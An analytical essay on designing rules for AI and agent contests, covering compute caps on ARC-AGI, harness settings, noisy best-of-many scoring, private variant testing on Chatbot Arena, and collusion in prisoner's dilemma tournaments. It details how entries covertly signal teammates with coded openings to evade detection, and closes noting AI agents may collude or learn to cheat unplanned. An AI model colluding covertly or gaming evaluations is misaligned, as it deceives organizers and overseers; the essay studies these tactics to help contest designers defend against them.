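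Systems outside the contest scored much higher by spending more. The top leaderboard entry in February 2026 solved 72.9% of tasks at $38.99 each, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). That was three times the contest winner's score at almost 200 times the cost.

By December the gap between contest entries and systems built on commercial models had nearly closed. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, and that four teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs came second in that contest and won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) credits a system from Imbue, which ran on the commercial model Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 95.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in mid-2026.

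| Test | Capped contest | Without the cap |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, 2025 and early 2026 | 24%, $0.20 per task | 72.9%, $38.99 per task |
| ARC-AGI-2, mid and late 2026 | 91.25% | 95.1%, $8.71 per task |
| ARC-AGI-3, December 2026 | 72.56% | 81.2% under the standard setup, 100% with a company's own settings |

The scores in the two columns don't all come from the same puzzles, so small gaps mean little. But ARC-AGI-2 entrants had the same four processors and 12 hours in both years, so the rise from 24% to 91.25% must have come from better open models, better methods and more preparation. The value of extra computing has also varied from year to year. ARC Prize (2024) was surprised that progress on a leaderboard with 1,000 times the contest's computing budget closely tracked progress in the contest that year.

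Nguyen and Trinh ran the reasoning model Qwen3.8-27B on the contest machine, where it generates about 490 tokens (word fragments) per second. In the 12 hours allowed, that makes about 21 million tokens, or 62,000 for each of roughly 340 test grids. This is enough for one long attempt at every grid, but not two. So they started every first attempt before any second one, cut off the model's reasoning at a fixed length, and had it follow each answer with a program they could test on the examples. The score rose from 26.81 to 44.03, about what the original model achieves without a time limit. They had also trained the model on its own correct solutions, but most of the gain came from the changes in procedure. Another entry, described in *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), lets the language model use at most 60% of the 12 hours, so that slow replies don't reduce the time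 for a second search method.

### Limits on what a model may remember

The ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard reports cost and also limits the information a model can keep. Under its standard *harness*, the software that runs an agent on the tasks, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI objected in July, and its post *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the increase to retaining the model's earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

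The organizers now publish results under both arrangements. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's next model, Astra, scored 54.8% for about $41,000 with the standard harness, and 99.9% for about $19,000 with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The comparison is fairly clean because the model and reasoning setting were the same, though the second harness also condenses long histories.

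The choice of harness can also change which model leads. Faisal reports that in December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard ranking with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 70.3%, but Astra reached 100% with its company's adapter. The standard harness compares companies' models on equal terms, but it leaves out a feature that customers may be able to switch on. However, organizers can't read preserved reasoning, while they can read notes. Publishing both scores seems right when one setting changes the results this much.

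### The same model for every entrant

A 2026 coding contest, the Gemma 4 Developer Agent competition, goes further and fixes which model entrants use. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the contest from an entrant's perspective. Each entry is a folder of settings specifying the agents and their prompts, tools and limits. The organizers run it with one of Google's open Gemma 4 models on four L4 processors. The agent receives reported problems in public Python projects one at a time and earns credit for each repair that passes hidden tests. The whole run is limited to 12 hours, so a slow agent misses the last tasks.

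Speed therefore affects how entrants design their agents. The largest model that Nguyen tested, with 31 billion parameters, generates about 35 tokens per second on long inputs. One popular public entry limits each task to eight minutes, enough for the model to generate at most about 17,000 tokens, and fewer when it spends time running tools. The server takes more than five minutes to start, which leaves time for about 89 tasks at eight minutes each. Entrants may add a small trained adapter to the model, but this slows generation by 9% to 13%. Running a second agent in parallel slows the first by about 10%. The contest also has a prize for small models, and one eligible model generates tokens 2.8 times as fast as the largest, so it rarely runs out of time.

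Nguyen tried six set-ups of the large model, from a plain public agent to more elaborate designs. They solved between 37 and 44 of the same 70 tasks, and statistical tests detected no difference between any two. Seventy tasks are too few to rule out a useful gain, especially as official scores vary from run to run. Fixing the model isolates the contribution of prompts and tools but, as here, it may also bring entrants' scores so close together that the organizers need many more tasks to rank them.

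Entrants in such a contest also spend some effort copying the organizers' server. In Nguyen's first local set-up, having "gemma4" in the model's name changed how the software labeled tool results. Nguyen then built eight checks to catch mismatches with the server. Publishing the exact scoring environment, as these organizers did in a starter notebook, reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it.

### Hard cap, separate classes or score against cost

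A hard cap suits a prize contest whose organizers can run the entries themselves. Small teams can compete, organizers can predict their bill, and nobody has to trust entrants' reports of what they used. A cap that requires entries to run offline excludes closed models, but a spending cap can allow them. The AI Cyber Challenge, for example, gave its finalists budgets that covered model calls. Neither kind of cap counts preparation, so organizers could also require every entrant to use the same model or ask entrants to report what they spent on training.

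Before setting a cap, the organizers should run a trial system to see what the cap allows per task, as Nguyen and Trinh did with their 62,000 tokens. They should also check which tasks the cap limits performance on. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write programs for 12 competitive games, with a budget of 128 matches against chosen opponents and 16 evaluations against a full pool of human-written programs. One model, GLM-5.3, reached first place in four games before using all its evaluations. In three others it improved early and then stalled, so it isn't clear that the budget held it back. In another game, Dorado, it rose from 41st to 2nd and was still gaining on its last evaluation, so the budget may have held it back there.

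Separate classes make sense when a contest has two questions worth asking and enough entrants for each. CAR-bench, a 2026 agent contest, has an open track for any model and a track in which every team uses OpenAI's open gpt-oss. The second track allows up to five model calls in sequence for each step of the baseline agent, and an average of 500,000 tokens per task. Parallel calls don't count toward the five, so the rule favors teams that request many answers at once and combine them. Teams report their own token use, which the organizers may check. The organizers also ask for a diagram so that reviewers can audit the sequence of calls. Each extra class requires more of this checking and adds limits that entrants will test.

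Publishing each entry's cost alongside its score shows how much more a higher score costs, without excluding any entry. It also reveals entries that score lower and cost more than another. *Think Through a Bottleneck* reports that its method scored 87.8% at $3.98 per task, and lists Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think at 84.6% for $13.62. On those figures, Deep Think is worse on both score and cost, though the cheaper result was reported by the method's own developers and comes from public puzzles.

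Cost figures can be unreliable. The solver that led in February cost $38.99 per task in the official test and $19.69 in its developer's own run on the public puzzles. A higher cost also doesn't always mean a higher reasoning setting. Under the standard harness, Astra's "medium" reasoning setting cost about $48,000 and scored 38.6%, while "max" cost $26,000 and scored 62.7%, because it needed fewer actions. The main weakness of cost reporting is that readers may look only at the score, which leaves developers with little reason to spend less. I expect a cap to change behavior more in a prize competition, but cost reporting is better for a standing benchmark because the useful budget changes too quickly to fix in advance.

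### Do limits lead to more understandable or more general methods?

People often defend tight limits by arguing that entrants who can't rely on brute force must find better ideas. AlexNot is the strongest example in favor of understandable methods. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes it as a puzzle solver with no neural network and reasoning that a person can read in full. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each, and ran on all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes. That left time to run it alongside NVARC's model, and together they scored 31.53%.

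Case and Danger set out to see how far they could get without deep learning, so the idea did not come from the limits, though a cap does make a method that needs so little computing more attractive. The measured benefit is small. Nguyen and Trinh put NVARC's released model at 28.96 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.94 points between identical runs of such models, so the pair's lead of about 2.6 points could be partly luck.

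NVARC is a counterexample. Its team gave up written reasoning at test time and used a model that outputs the finished grid, a choice the team's employer attributes to the time limit. This leaves outsiders less to read than a slower model that writes out its steps would.

The evidence on generality is just as divided. Tufa Labs won a mid-season ARC-AGI-3 prize in June with an agent that runs a small open model and lets it write its own Python code. According to ARC Prize, the team kept its software light and generic, and found that hand-crafted tools made the model perform worse. The third-placed team had its best run with all of its extra machinery switched off. Tufa attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images, so the cap may have contributed little to those gains.

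Nguyen and Trinh's best ARC-AGI-2 entry became more specialized because of the cap. Its model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 512 sub-networks called experts in each layer and uses only a few for any one token. The experts filled most of the memory that the model needed to work on several puzzles at once, so Nguyen and Trinh removed 42% of them, leaving 296 per layer. They chose which to keep partly from records of which experts were active on ARC training puzzles, and also kept some that matter for writing programs. The entry scored 56.67.

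## Limiting entries and repeated attempts

Rules also determine how many tries each team gets. An agent that repeats the same tasks often gets a different score, so a team with many tries can climb the ranking without improving its agent. If only the best try counts, teams also benefit from building erratic agents and spending effort on more entries.

### The best of *n* noisy scores

The Gemma 4 coding contest, in which teams build agents around the same models, accepts one submission per team per day and scores it publicly on 58 hidden tasks. Nguyen used repeated submissions of unchanged files to estimate that a single score has a standard deviation of about 1.5 tasks. One set of files, submitted ten times, solved between 8 and 11 tasks each time.

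Suppose an unchanged agent's scores are independent and roughly normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of *n* scores falls below a value *x* only if all *n* do, which has probability Φ((*x* − μ)/σ)ⁿ, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The mean of the resulting distribution is

expected best score = μ + *m* × σ

where *m* depends only on the number of tries.

| Tries | *m* | Expected gain in tasks, σ = 1.5 | Expected gain if each score averages four runs |
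|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 | 1.9 |

A team that submits the same files every day for a month can therefore expect a best score about three tasks above its agent's true level. It would have a roughly even chance of beating a team that submits only once with an agent that is truly three tasks better. Most of the gain comes from the early submissions, so cutting the limit from 30 to 10 removes only a quarter of it.

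The gain is also proportional to the standard deviation, σ, which favors unreliable agents. An agent that solves one fewer task on average than another, but has a standard deviation of 2.5 instead of 1.5, has a higher expected best score in ten attempts.

Teams usually submit different versions, so part of the gain is real. If the versions' true levels have a standard deviation of τ, the true level of the top-scoring version is above the average by *m*τ²/√(τ² + σ²), and luck adds *m*σ²/√(τ² + σ²) to its score. When τ and σ are equal, half of the apparent improvement is luck.

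Some benchmarks count the best try by design. In the game-programming benchmark from Yang and colleagues, an agent's official result is its highest rating from up to 16 full evaluations. They repeat the whole process three times and report the median, but each of the three results is already a best of several, so the median still includes any inflation from picking the best. The rule has a good purpose, since it lets the agent try a risky change without losing a stronger version. In the game Dorado, for example, GLM-5.3 returned to its best program after experiments that dropped it to 46th and 43rd place.

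### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The votes produce a public ranking with scores that work much like chess ratings. A model rated 10 points above another should win about 51% of the votes between them, and one rated 100 points above should win about 64%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that some developers tested many variants privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025. The sample contained no private variants from academic labs.

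The paper gives two inconsistent simulated estimates of the advantage, about 100 points from 10 variants and about 50 points from 20. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the 100-point figure came from a variance the researchers had picked arbitrarily, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, and that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for.

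The overlap shows that the copies performed alike, but a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains from luck. However, the operators seem to be about right on the size of that gain. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) estimates that picking the best of 27 variants adds 45 points when models have a median of 163 votes each, but only about 10 points at 3,464 votes. The gain from luck shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of votes, so these figures are consistent with each other and with the operators' 11 points.

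Private testing also gives developers information about Arena's users. When Singh and colleagues tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. In a separate experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test resembling Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, it is plausible that developers with many private tests fit their models to what Arena's users ask and like. More votes won't correct for that, because those users do prefer the model.

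Singh and colleagues asked Arena's operators to publish every result permanently, including private ones, and to set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time. Arena has done neither. Its policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, lets developers test several variants anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant early. The only limit is the site's capacity. If a developer later releases a model it tested this way, the score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. The newer version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms.

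Restarting the vote count at release would remove the luck completely. If the old votes stay in the score, a lucky 11-point gain from 3,000 votes would still add about 7 points after 2,000 new votes.

### When only first place pays

When only the winner gets a prize, a team with a single entry can also gain by making its agent less reliable. Suppose nine agents each reliably solve 60 of 100 tasks. A tenth agent that does the same has a one-in-ten chance of winning the tiebreak. If its builder changes it to solve either 48 or 68 tasks with equal probability, its average falls to 58 but it wins half the time.

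In forecasting contests, the same incentive makes people exaggerate. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters who think an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. A common scoring rule gives 1 − (*y* − *x*)², where *y* is the forecast and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Forecasters who are paid their own scores do best by reporting what they believe. But if the higher score takes the whole prize, the first forecaster wins only when the event doesn't happen if she reports honestly. The table shows what she would gain, by her own estimate, from reporting 95% instead. The last column gives her chances under the lottery Witkowski and colleagues propose.

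| First forecaster's report | Expected score | Chance of winning, highest score | Chance of winning, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.840 | 20% | 50.5% |
| 95% | 0.818 | 80% | 49.4% |

Real entrants have used such strategies. Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games, modeled both the games and the entries his competitors were likely to submit. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

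Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes fully determine the winner, honesty can't always be strictly the best strategy. Their lottery therefore draws the winner at random, giving forecaster *i* out of *n* this chance of winning:

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (score of *i* − average score of the others)

A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so her best strategy is to maximize her own expected score by reporting honestly. With *n* forecasters, however, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/*n*, so even a perfect forecaster in a contest of 100 wins at most 2% of the time. For contests with many events, the proposal is to hold a separate lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If the events are independent and the forecasters treat them as independent, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of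 events grows.

It grows slowly, though. Suppose the two forecasters in the example honestly repeat their reports on many independent events whose true probability is 80%. Comparing total scores would pick the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 170 events. The lotteries would need about 27,000, so skilled, honest forecasters fare much worse under them. Paying everyone by score avoids both problems, but as Witkowski and colleagues note, a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer.

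### Remedies and their cost to honest entrants

A cap on submissions is the simplest remedy. It also saves organizers time, which matters more now that agents can produce entries with little effort. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that many entries in its 2026 contest were small changes to existing top entries, and that there were too many to inspect each by hand. But a cap penalizes honest mistakes. With one submission a day, a team whose files fail to load loses a day. To prevent this, organizers can offer unlimited unscored test runs to check that an entry works. A cap on the total number of scored entries is also better than a daily one, which gives more tries to teams that start early.

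Another approach is to reveal less on the public leaderboard. In a contest with yes-or-no predictions, an entrant can submit many random answer sheets, keep those that score above 50%, and take the majority answer to each question. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that the combined sheet scores better than chance on the leaderboard's questions but no better than chance on new ones. Their alternative works as follows:

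1. Keep the team's best published error rate so far.
2. Measure the new submission's error rate on the hidden data.
3. If it is lower than the previous best by more than a set step, publish it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise, publish the previous best again.

Blum and Hardt also give a version that chooses the step automatically. A new submission must improve on the best one so far by more than *s*/√*n*, where *n* is the number of test items and *s* is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences in error between the two. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, and the rankings barely changed. Because little overfitting had occurred in that contest, the result is evidence that the method does little harm to honest rankings, but not that it stops abuse in practice.

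On a small test, the method hides real progress. A new version must achieve a net gain of roughly the square root of the number of tasks whose result changed. On a 58-task leaderboard, a version that solves six tasks it used to fail and fails four it used to solve has changed ten results, so it would need a net gain of more than three, and its gain of two would not register. The method also doesn't fully solve the problem for agents whose scores vary between runs, since a lucky run can still exceed the required gain. Extra accounts weaken it too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

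Publishing every attempt lets readers correct for luck without limiting how much anyone can test. But companies would have to reveal results for unreleased products, and small teams might hesitate to try unusual ideas if every failure stays on record. Publishing only the number of attempts and the best and average scores would address much of these concerns.

A final run on unseen tasks removes the effect of luck in choosing a version, provided each team names its entry beforehand. In three experiments, Nguyen picked the best of several modified agents and tested it on new tasks. The leads over the original agent fell from 6.2, 1.0 and 5.2 percentage points to −0.35, −0.39 and 4.10, respectively. The remaining 4.10-point lead was not statistically significant under a test set in advance.

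Organizers can lose this benefit if they automatically count each team's best result on the hidden tasks. In the forum thread *Will there be a hidden private test set*, an entrant in a contest with this rule objects that teams can then raise their chance of winning just by submitting more. If teams must instead choose which version counts, an honest team may choose the wrong one. Letting each team name two versions reduces this risk and adds only a little luck.

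Even with a named entry, a single final run is noisy. If two agents truly differ by two tasks out of 58, with the same standard deviation of 1.5, the weaker one finishes ahead about 17% of the time. Averaging each agent's score over ten runs reduces this to below 1%. But a run in the Gemma contest can take up to 12 hours, so ten runs could take 120 hours per agent. This shuts out small teams if entrants pay for the runs. If the organizers pay, they may be able to afford repeated runs only for the leading entries, which would exclude a good agent that had an unlucky first run.

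## Dealing with secret coordination between entrants

When entrants play against one another, a team with many entries can use most of them to help one win. The best-documented case comes from tournaments of the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a simple game that researchers use to study cooperation.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In each round of the game, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But over 200 rounds, two players who always cooperate score 600 points each, while two who always defect score only 200.

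Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments in which computer programs played this game against each other. A simple program called tit-for-tat won both. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. It doesn't depend on secrecy, since an opponent who knows the rule does best by cooperating until the very end. Axelrod advised designers never to defect first, to return both cooperation and defection, not to try to outscore the opponent, and not to be too clever.

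Later work qualified this advice. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper ran 45,600 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. No strategy did well across all the tournaments, and the winners of earlier tournaments no longer ranked near the top. Programs did best when they cooperated about as often as the field as a whole, and some cleverness helped. Tit-for-tat therefore won partly because of which other programs had entered. An entrant who can submit many programs can choose part of the field.

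### How helpers lift a leader

A 2004 competition marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work, and this time researchers could enter more than one program. A group from the University of Southampton entered 112 of the 223 programs, just over half. *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (Rogers, Dash and colleagues, 2007) explains that these formed four teams of 28, each with a leader and helpers. Each program opened with a fixed series of moves that identified it to its teammates. The helpers then kept cooperating with their leader while it defected against them. They also cooperated with each other and defected against everyone else.

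A small example shows why this works. Suppose 15 programs play each other and all use tit-for-tat. Each earns 3 points per round from each of its 14 opponents, or 42 in total. Now one entrant turns five of the programs into a leader and four helpers. The leader still plays tit-for-tat against outsiders. Leaving aside the opening moves, the totals become:

| Program | Points per round, all opponents | Change |
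|---|---|---|
| Leader | 10 × 3 + 4 × 5 = 50 | +8 |
| Each of 10 outsiders | 10 × 3 + 4 × 1 = 34 | −8 |
| Each of 4 helpers | 10 × 1 + 3 × 3 + 0 = 19 | −23 |

Each helper widens the leader's lead by 4 points per round, because the leader gets 5 points from it and an outsider gets only 1. Half of that gap comes from what the helpers give the leader, and half from what they take from its rivals.

With 27 helpers and 200 rounds per game, the same calculation predicts a lead of 21,600 points. In the 2004 event without noise, Southampton's programs took the first three places, and the winner led the best outsider by 16,446 points. The estimate is crude but has the right order of magnitude.

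With enough helpers, even a mediocre leader can win. Slany and Kienreich calculate how many it needs in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If the leader averages *B* points per round against programs outside its group, and the best independent program averages *A* against them, the helpers' share of the field must exceed (*A* − *B*)/(4 + *A* − *B*) under the usual payoffs. A leader that averages half a point less than the best independent program therefore needs helpers to make up just over a ninth of the field.

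None of this broke the rules. *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team* (Lewis, 2004), the university's announcement of the win, openly describes a method that lets agents collude instead of competing. But the organizers had not published a limit on entries. After an organizer gave Slany and Kienreich the impression that groups were welcome, they submitted more than 11,000 helpers for one leader, and the organizers then admitted only one helper. Slany and Kienreich estimate that 100 more helpers would have given them first place by 43%.

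### Recognizing teammates despite noise

The 2004 competition also had a noisy event, in which each move had a small chance of being reversed. Noise hurts tit-for-tat because when two such programs meet, one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. Teammates that recognize each other avoid this because they cooperate regardless of what the other seems to do.

But noise can also garble the opening moves. A longer opening makes an outsider less likely to play the same moves by chance. If the opening has *L* moves, with one code for leaders and one for helpers, the probability that an outsider matches neither code is 1 − 2/2ᴸ. But both teammates must also play their openings without error. If each move goes wrong with probability γ, the chance of that is (1 − γ)²ᴸ. At 10% noise, both teammates play a seven-move opening correctly only 23% of the time. Rogers and colleagues found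 that about seven moves worked best without noise, but only three with it.

They realized that this was the same problem as sending a message over a bad telephone line. Engineers solve that problem with *error-correcting codes*, which add extra symbols so that the receiver can work out the message even if some of them arrive wrong. Rogers and colleagues tested several codes with one leader and four helpers against 18 other programs:

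| Opening | Moves | Teammates recognize each other | Outsider identified as such | Leader's score ÷ tit-for-tat's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 3 | 53% | 75% | 1.14 |
| Hamming code, corrects one error | 7 | 72% | 88% | 1.18 |
| BCH code, corrects three errors | 15 | 89% | 94% | 1.22 |

The team used the Hamming code in 2004 and won by 13%. In its simulations, noise made collusion more effective. A leader with two helpers won 36% of tournaments without noise and 86% with 10% noise, because noise disrupted cooperation among the other programs more than it disrupted recognition within the team. Organizers who add noise to make a contest more realistic should check whether it favors teams.

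### The 2005 rerun

In 2005 the organizers limited each institution to 20 programs, but the cap was too high to make much difference. By the calculation above, 20 helpers are worth 16,000 points in a 200-round game. Many more researchers had adopted secret coordination by then, and representatives of different teams took three of the top four places in the standard event, which had 192 programs. Slany and Kienreich's leader won it with 20 helpers. Southampton won the noisy event by 5%, this time with the BCH code.

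A separate event allowed only one program per team, so teams had no helper programs to rely on and had to build one that could cooperate with other teams' programs. APavlov, by Jia-Wei Li, won against a field of 50 programs. OmegaTitForTat, by Slany and Kienreich, finished 1.2% behind. It mostly plays tit-for-tat, but it cooperates twice in a row when it detects a cycle of retaliation, and it stops cooperating with opponents that seem to act randomly. APavlov also seems to have been designed to repair broken cooperation.

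The two events used the same game in the same year, so comparing them gives better evidence than most case histories. But the entrants differed, and OmegaTitForTat did not play in the standard event, so we can't tell from the results how much of the difference came from the entry limit.

### Can organizers detect colluders?

A one-entry rule works only if organizers can tell who is behind each entry. In 2004 Slany and Kienreich also submitted programs under the name of an invented Romanian student, and deliberately misspelled words to make the email look authentic. The organizers apparently never noticed. One of the disguised programs came fifth in the standard event in 2005, and apparently they didn't detect that either.

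Slany and Kienreich also prove that no general method can recognize collusion, even with access to the source code. In their definition, two programs collude if, after an opening of a given length, one defects for a given number of moves while the other cooperates. Given any program *M*, suppose one player runs *M* and makes the required moves only if *M* finishes, while the other always cooperates. These players collude exactly when *M* finishes, so a perfect detector could determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can do.

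The proof relies on programs that may run forever. A tournament has a limited number of rounds, and organizers can limit the time for each move, so they can play the games and look for the pattern. But they can't see intent. Slany and Kienreich acknowledge that their definition also covers a program that always defects and an unrelated one that always cooperates.

Slany and Kienreich suspected collusion in the single-entry event because two of the lowest-scoring programs kept cooperating with APavlov while it defected against them, but did not do so with standard programs. They then found that the two programs behaved the same way toward OmegaTitForTat, for which Slany and Kienreich had arranged no help. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat, both strong programs, had apparently triggered this behavior by accident while trying to restore cooperation, and Slany and Kienreich concluded that their suspicion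 was probably wrong.

Organizers could replay a suspected helper against a copy of the leader with a different opening. They would need to change several moves, since the BCH code tolerates three errors. If the helper stops cooperating, it was responding to the opening. But the two weak programs might also have failed this test, so a failure should prompt an investigation, not automatic disqualification.

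### Changing the format

Organizers can avoid most of these judgments by making collusion ineffective. One idea is to hold repeated rounds and eliminate low-scoring programs, which should remove helpers because they sacrifice their own scores. Rogers and colleagues tested this with 10% noise and a team of one leader and four helpers. The team won 96% of ordinary tournaments and 100% of those in which each round eliminated the program with the lowest total so far. It won 55% when each round eliminated the program with the lowest score in that round, largely because single-round scores were more random.

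Elimination failed because the helpers usually ranked just below the leader. They gained more from cooperating with each other than they lost to the leader. Elimination had been moderately effective in earlier tests without noise, so organizers should test it under the conditions of their own contest.

Ignoring games between teammates doesn't solve the problem either. In the 15-program example, the leader would still average 3 points per round in its remaining games, while outsiders would average 2.43 because they still have to play the helpers. Organizers would have to remove the helpers from everyone's schedule, by admitting one program per team or by scoring every entry only against a fixed panel of opponents that they control.

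A panel also protects against entrants who submit extra entries under false names, because those entries never meet the leader or its rivals. This is partly why the Cyber Grand Challenge's organizers used their own attacks in the qualifier. But entrants will fit their programs to the panel. A varied panel with some hidden members would reduce this, and the results from Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that variety matters a lot.

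### Bridge, where partners have to signal

A ban on signals makes no sense if teamwork is part of what the contest tests. In bridge, two pairs compete, and players can't see their partner's cards. They start with an auction, in which a bid both proposes a contract and tells the bidder's partner something about the bidder's hand. One player, the declarer, then tries to fulfill the winning contract with their partner's cards face up on the table. The two defenders signal to each other through the cards they play.

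In bridge, partners may invent their own meanings for bids and cards, but they must disclose them to their opponents. PZBS's *Partnership Understandings*, the Polish federation's English text of Law 40 of the Laws of Duplicate Bridge, extends this duty to agreements that partners never discussed but developed by playing together. Players may depart from their announced methods to fool the opponents, as long as their partner has no more reason than the opponents to expect it. If they do this repeatedly, it becomes an agreement that they must disclose.

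Bridge players disclose their methods in two main ways. A *convention card*, which the Laws call a system card, lists a pair's agreements. Opponents may consult it when it is their turn, but the pair normally may not use it to refresh their own memory during play. An *alert* is a warning during the auction. Under the Irish association's regulations, its purpose is to tell opponents that partner's call has a special meaning (CBAI, 2024). The World Bridge Federation's alerting policy asks players to respect the spirit of the rule as well as the letter (WBF, 2023).

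When a failure to disclose harms the opponents, the director adjusts the score. Under its systems policy for world championships, the WBF (2023) also presumes harm if a pair leaves a required item off its card and the opponents then miss their best contract. Without this presumption, the opponents would have to show what they would have done with information they never had.

### Signals that stay secret after disclosure

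Partners can publish a rule and still hide the messages they send with it. *Encrypted Signals* (2012), a thread on a bridge forum, gives an example. A defender leads the fourth-highest card of a suit when holding an even number of trumps, but the third- or fifth-highest when holding an odd number. Suppose the auction has shown that declarer has six trumps and dummy, declarer's partner, has two, which leaves five for the defenders. A defender with two knows that the leader has three, an odd number, and can therefore interpret the lead. Declarer knows the rule but can't interpret the lead without knowing how the five trumps are divided.

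The mathematician Peter Winkler wrote about such methods in *The Advent of Cryptology in the Game of Bridge* (1983). In his short story *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, the narrator complains about a club full of codebreakers. His partner replies that the opponents have explained all their agreements and can't be made to reveal what they deduce from their own cards.

The method in these cases can be inspected, but declarer can't read the messages in time to use them. The federation therefore bans signals whose meaning depends on a key that only the defenders have, and requires every signal to have a defined meaning. Without the second rule, a pair could use a code while claiming to play its small cards at random. A player in *Encrypted Signals* points out that opponents can hardly tell the difference. EBL (2026), the European league's current policy, contains both rules.

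### The dispute over unusual systems

Some methods are fully disclosed and readable but so unfamiliar that opponents struggle to respond. In a *forcing pass* system in bridge, a player with a strong hand passes, so a player with a weak hand has to bid. The World Bridge Federation classes this as a Highly Unusual Method. Its 2023 policy permits such systems only in the knockout stages of its main team championships. The pair must submit its full system in advance, and its team must usually reveal its line-up first. Opponents may bring a written defense of up to 50 words and change their own bidding.

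Some lesser events also allow each pair up to three Brown Sticker methods, a milder group of unusual bids. The pair must file a workable defense against each one for opponents to use. These aids can be temporary, and in January 2025 the WBF stopped allowing written defenses against the Multi, a well-known artificial opening, presumably because players had learned to deal with it.

Supporters of these limits make a reasonable case. A contributor to *Forcing Pass Systems*, another forum thread, argues that it is unfair to make everyone prepare for every strange method in a short event, that spectators can't follow the bidding, and that results become more random. Another contributor there thinks the main advantage of unusual systems is usually their obscurity. A player in *chess openings vs bridge bidding systems* (2010) says preparation matters more in bridge than in chess because partners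 can't discuss a response at the table.

Opponents reply that every convention was once new. *Forcing pass systems* quotes the bidding theorist Łukasz Sławiński, who wrote in 1978 that the freedom to use any system is vital to the development of bidding theory. A player who can use an invention in only a few matches a year has less reason to work on it. But neither side measures how many good ideas the rules have suppressed.

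In a poll of 141 forum users in *Forcing Pass Systems*, 27% would always allow forcing pass in top events, 59% would allow it only in longer matches, and 14% would ban it. Forum users are not a random sample of players, but the middle position makes sense. A long match gives opponents time to prepare, so a system that still wins probably has some merit beyond surprise.

Organizers of AI contests could estimate how much an unusual method gains from obscurity. They could run the same match twice, give the opponents time to study the method in only one of the runs, and compare the results.

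### Choosing a rule for AI agents

If a contest is meant to measure individual ability, organizers should start by removing the gain from coordination. They can score agents separately or against a panel, such as the pool of human-written programs in the game-programming benchmark described earlier. If entrants must face each other, limiting each team to one entry helps, but only if organizers check identities. Hiding opponents' names is not enough, since the prisoner's dilemma programs recognized each other by their moves alone.

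A ban on private signals is still a useful backup because it lets organizers disqualify colluders they catch. But it works only if organizers can detect the collusion, and agents can coordinate without their developers planning it. Agents can even learn to cheat from teammates.

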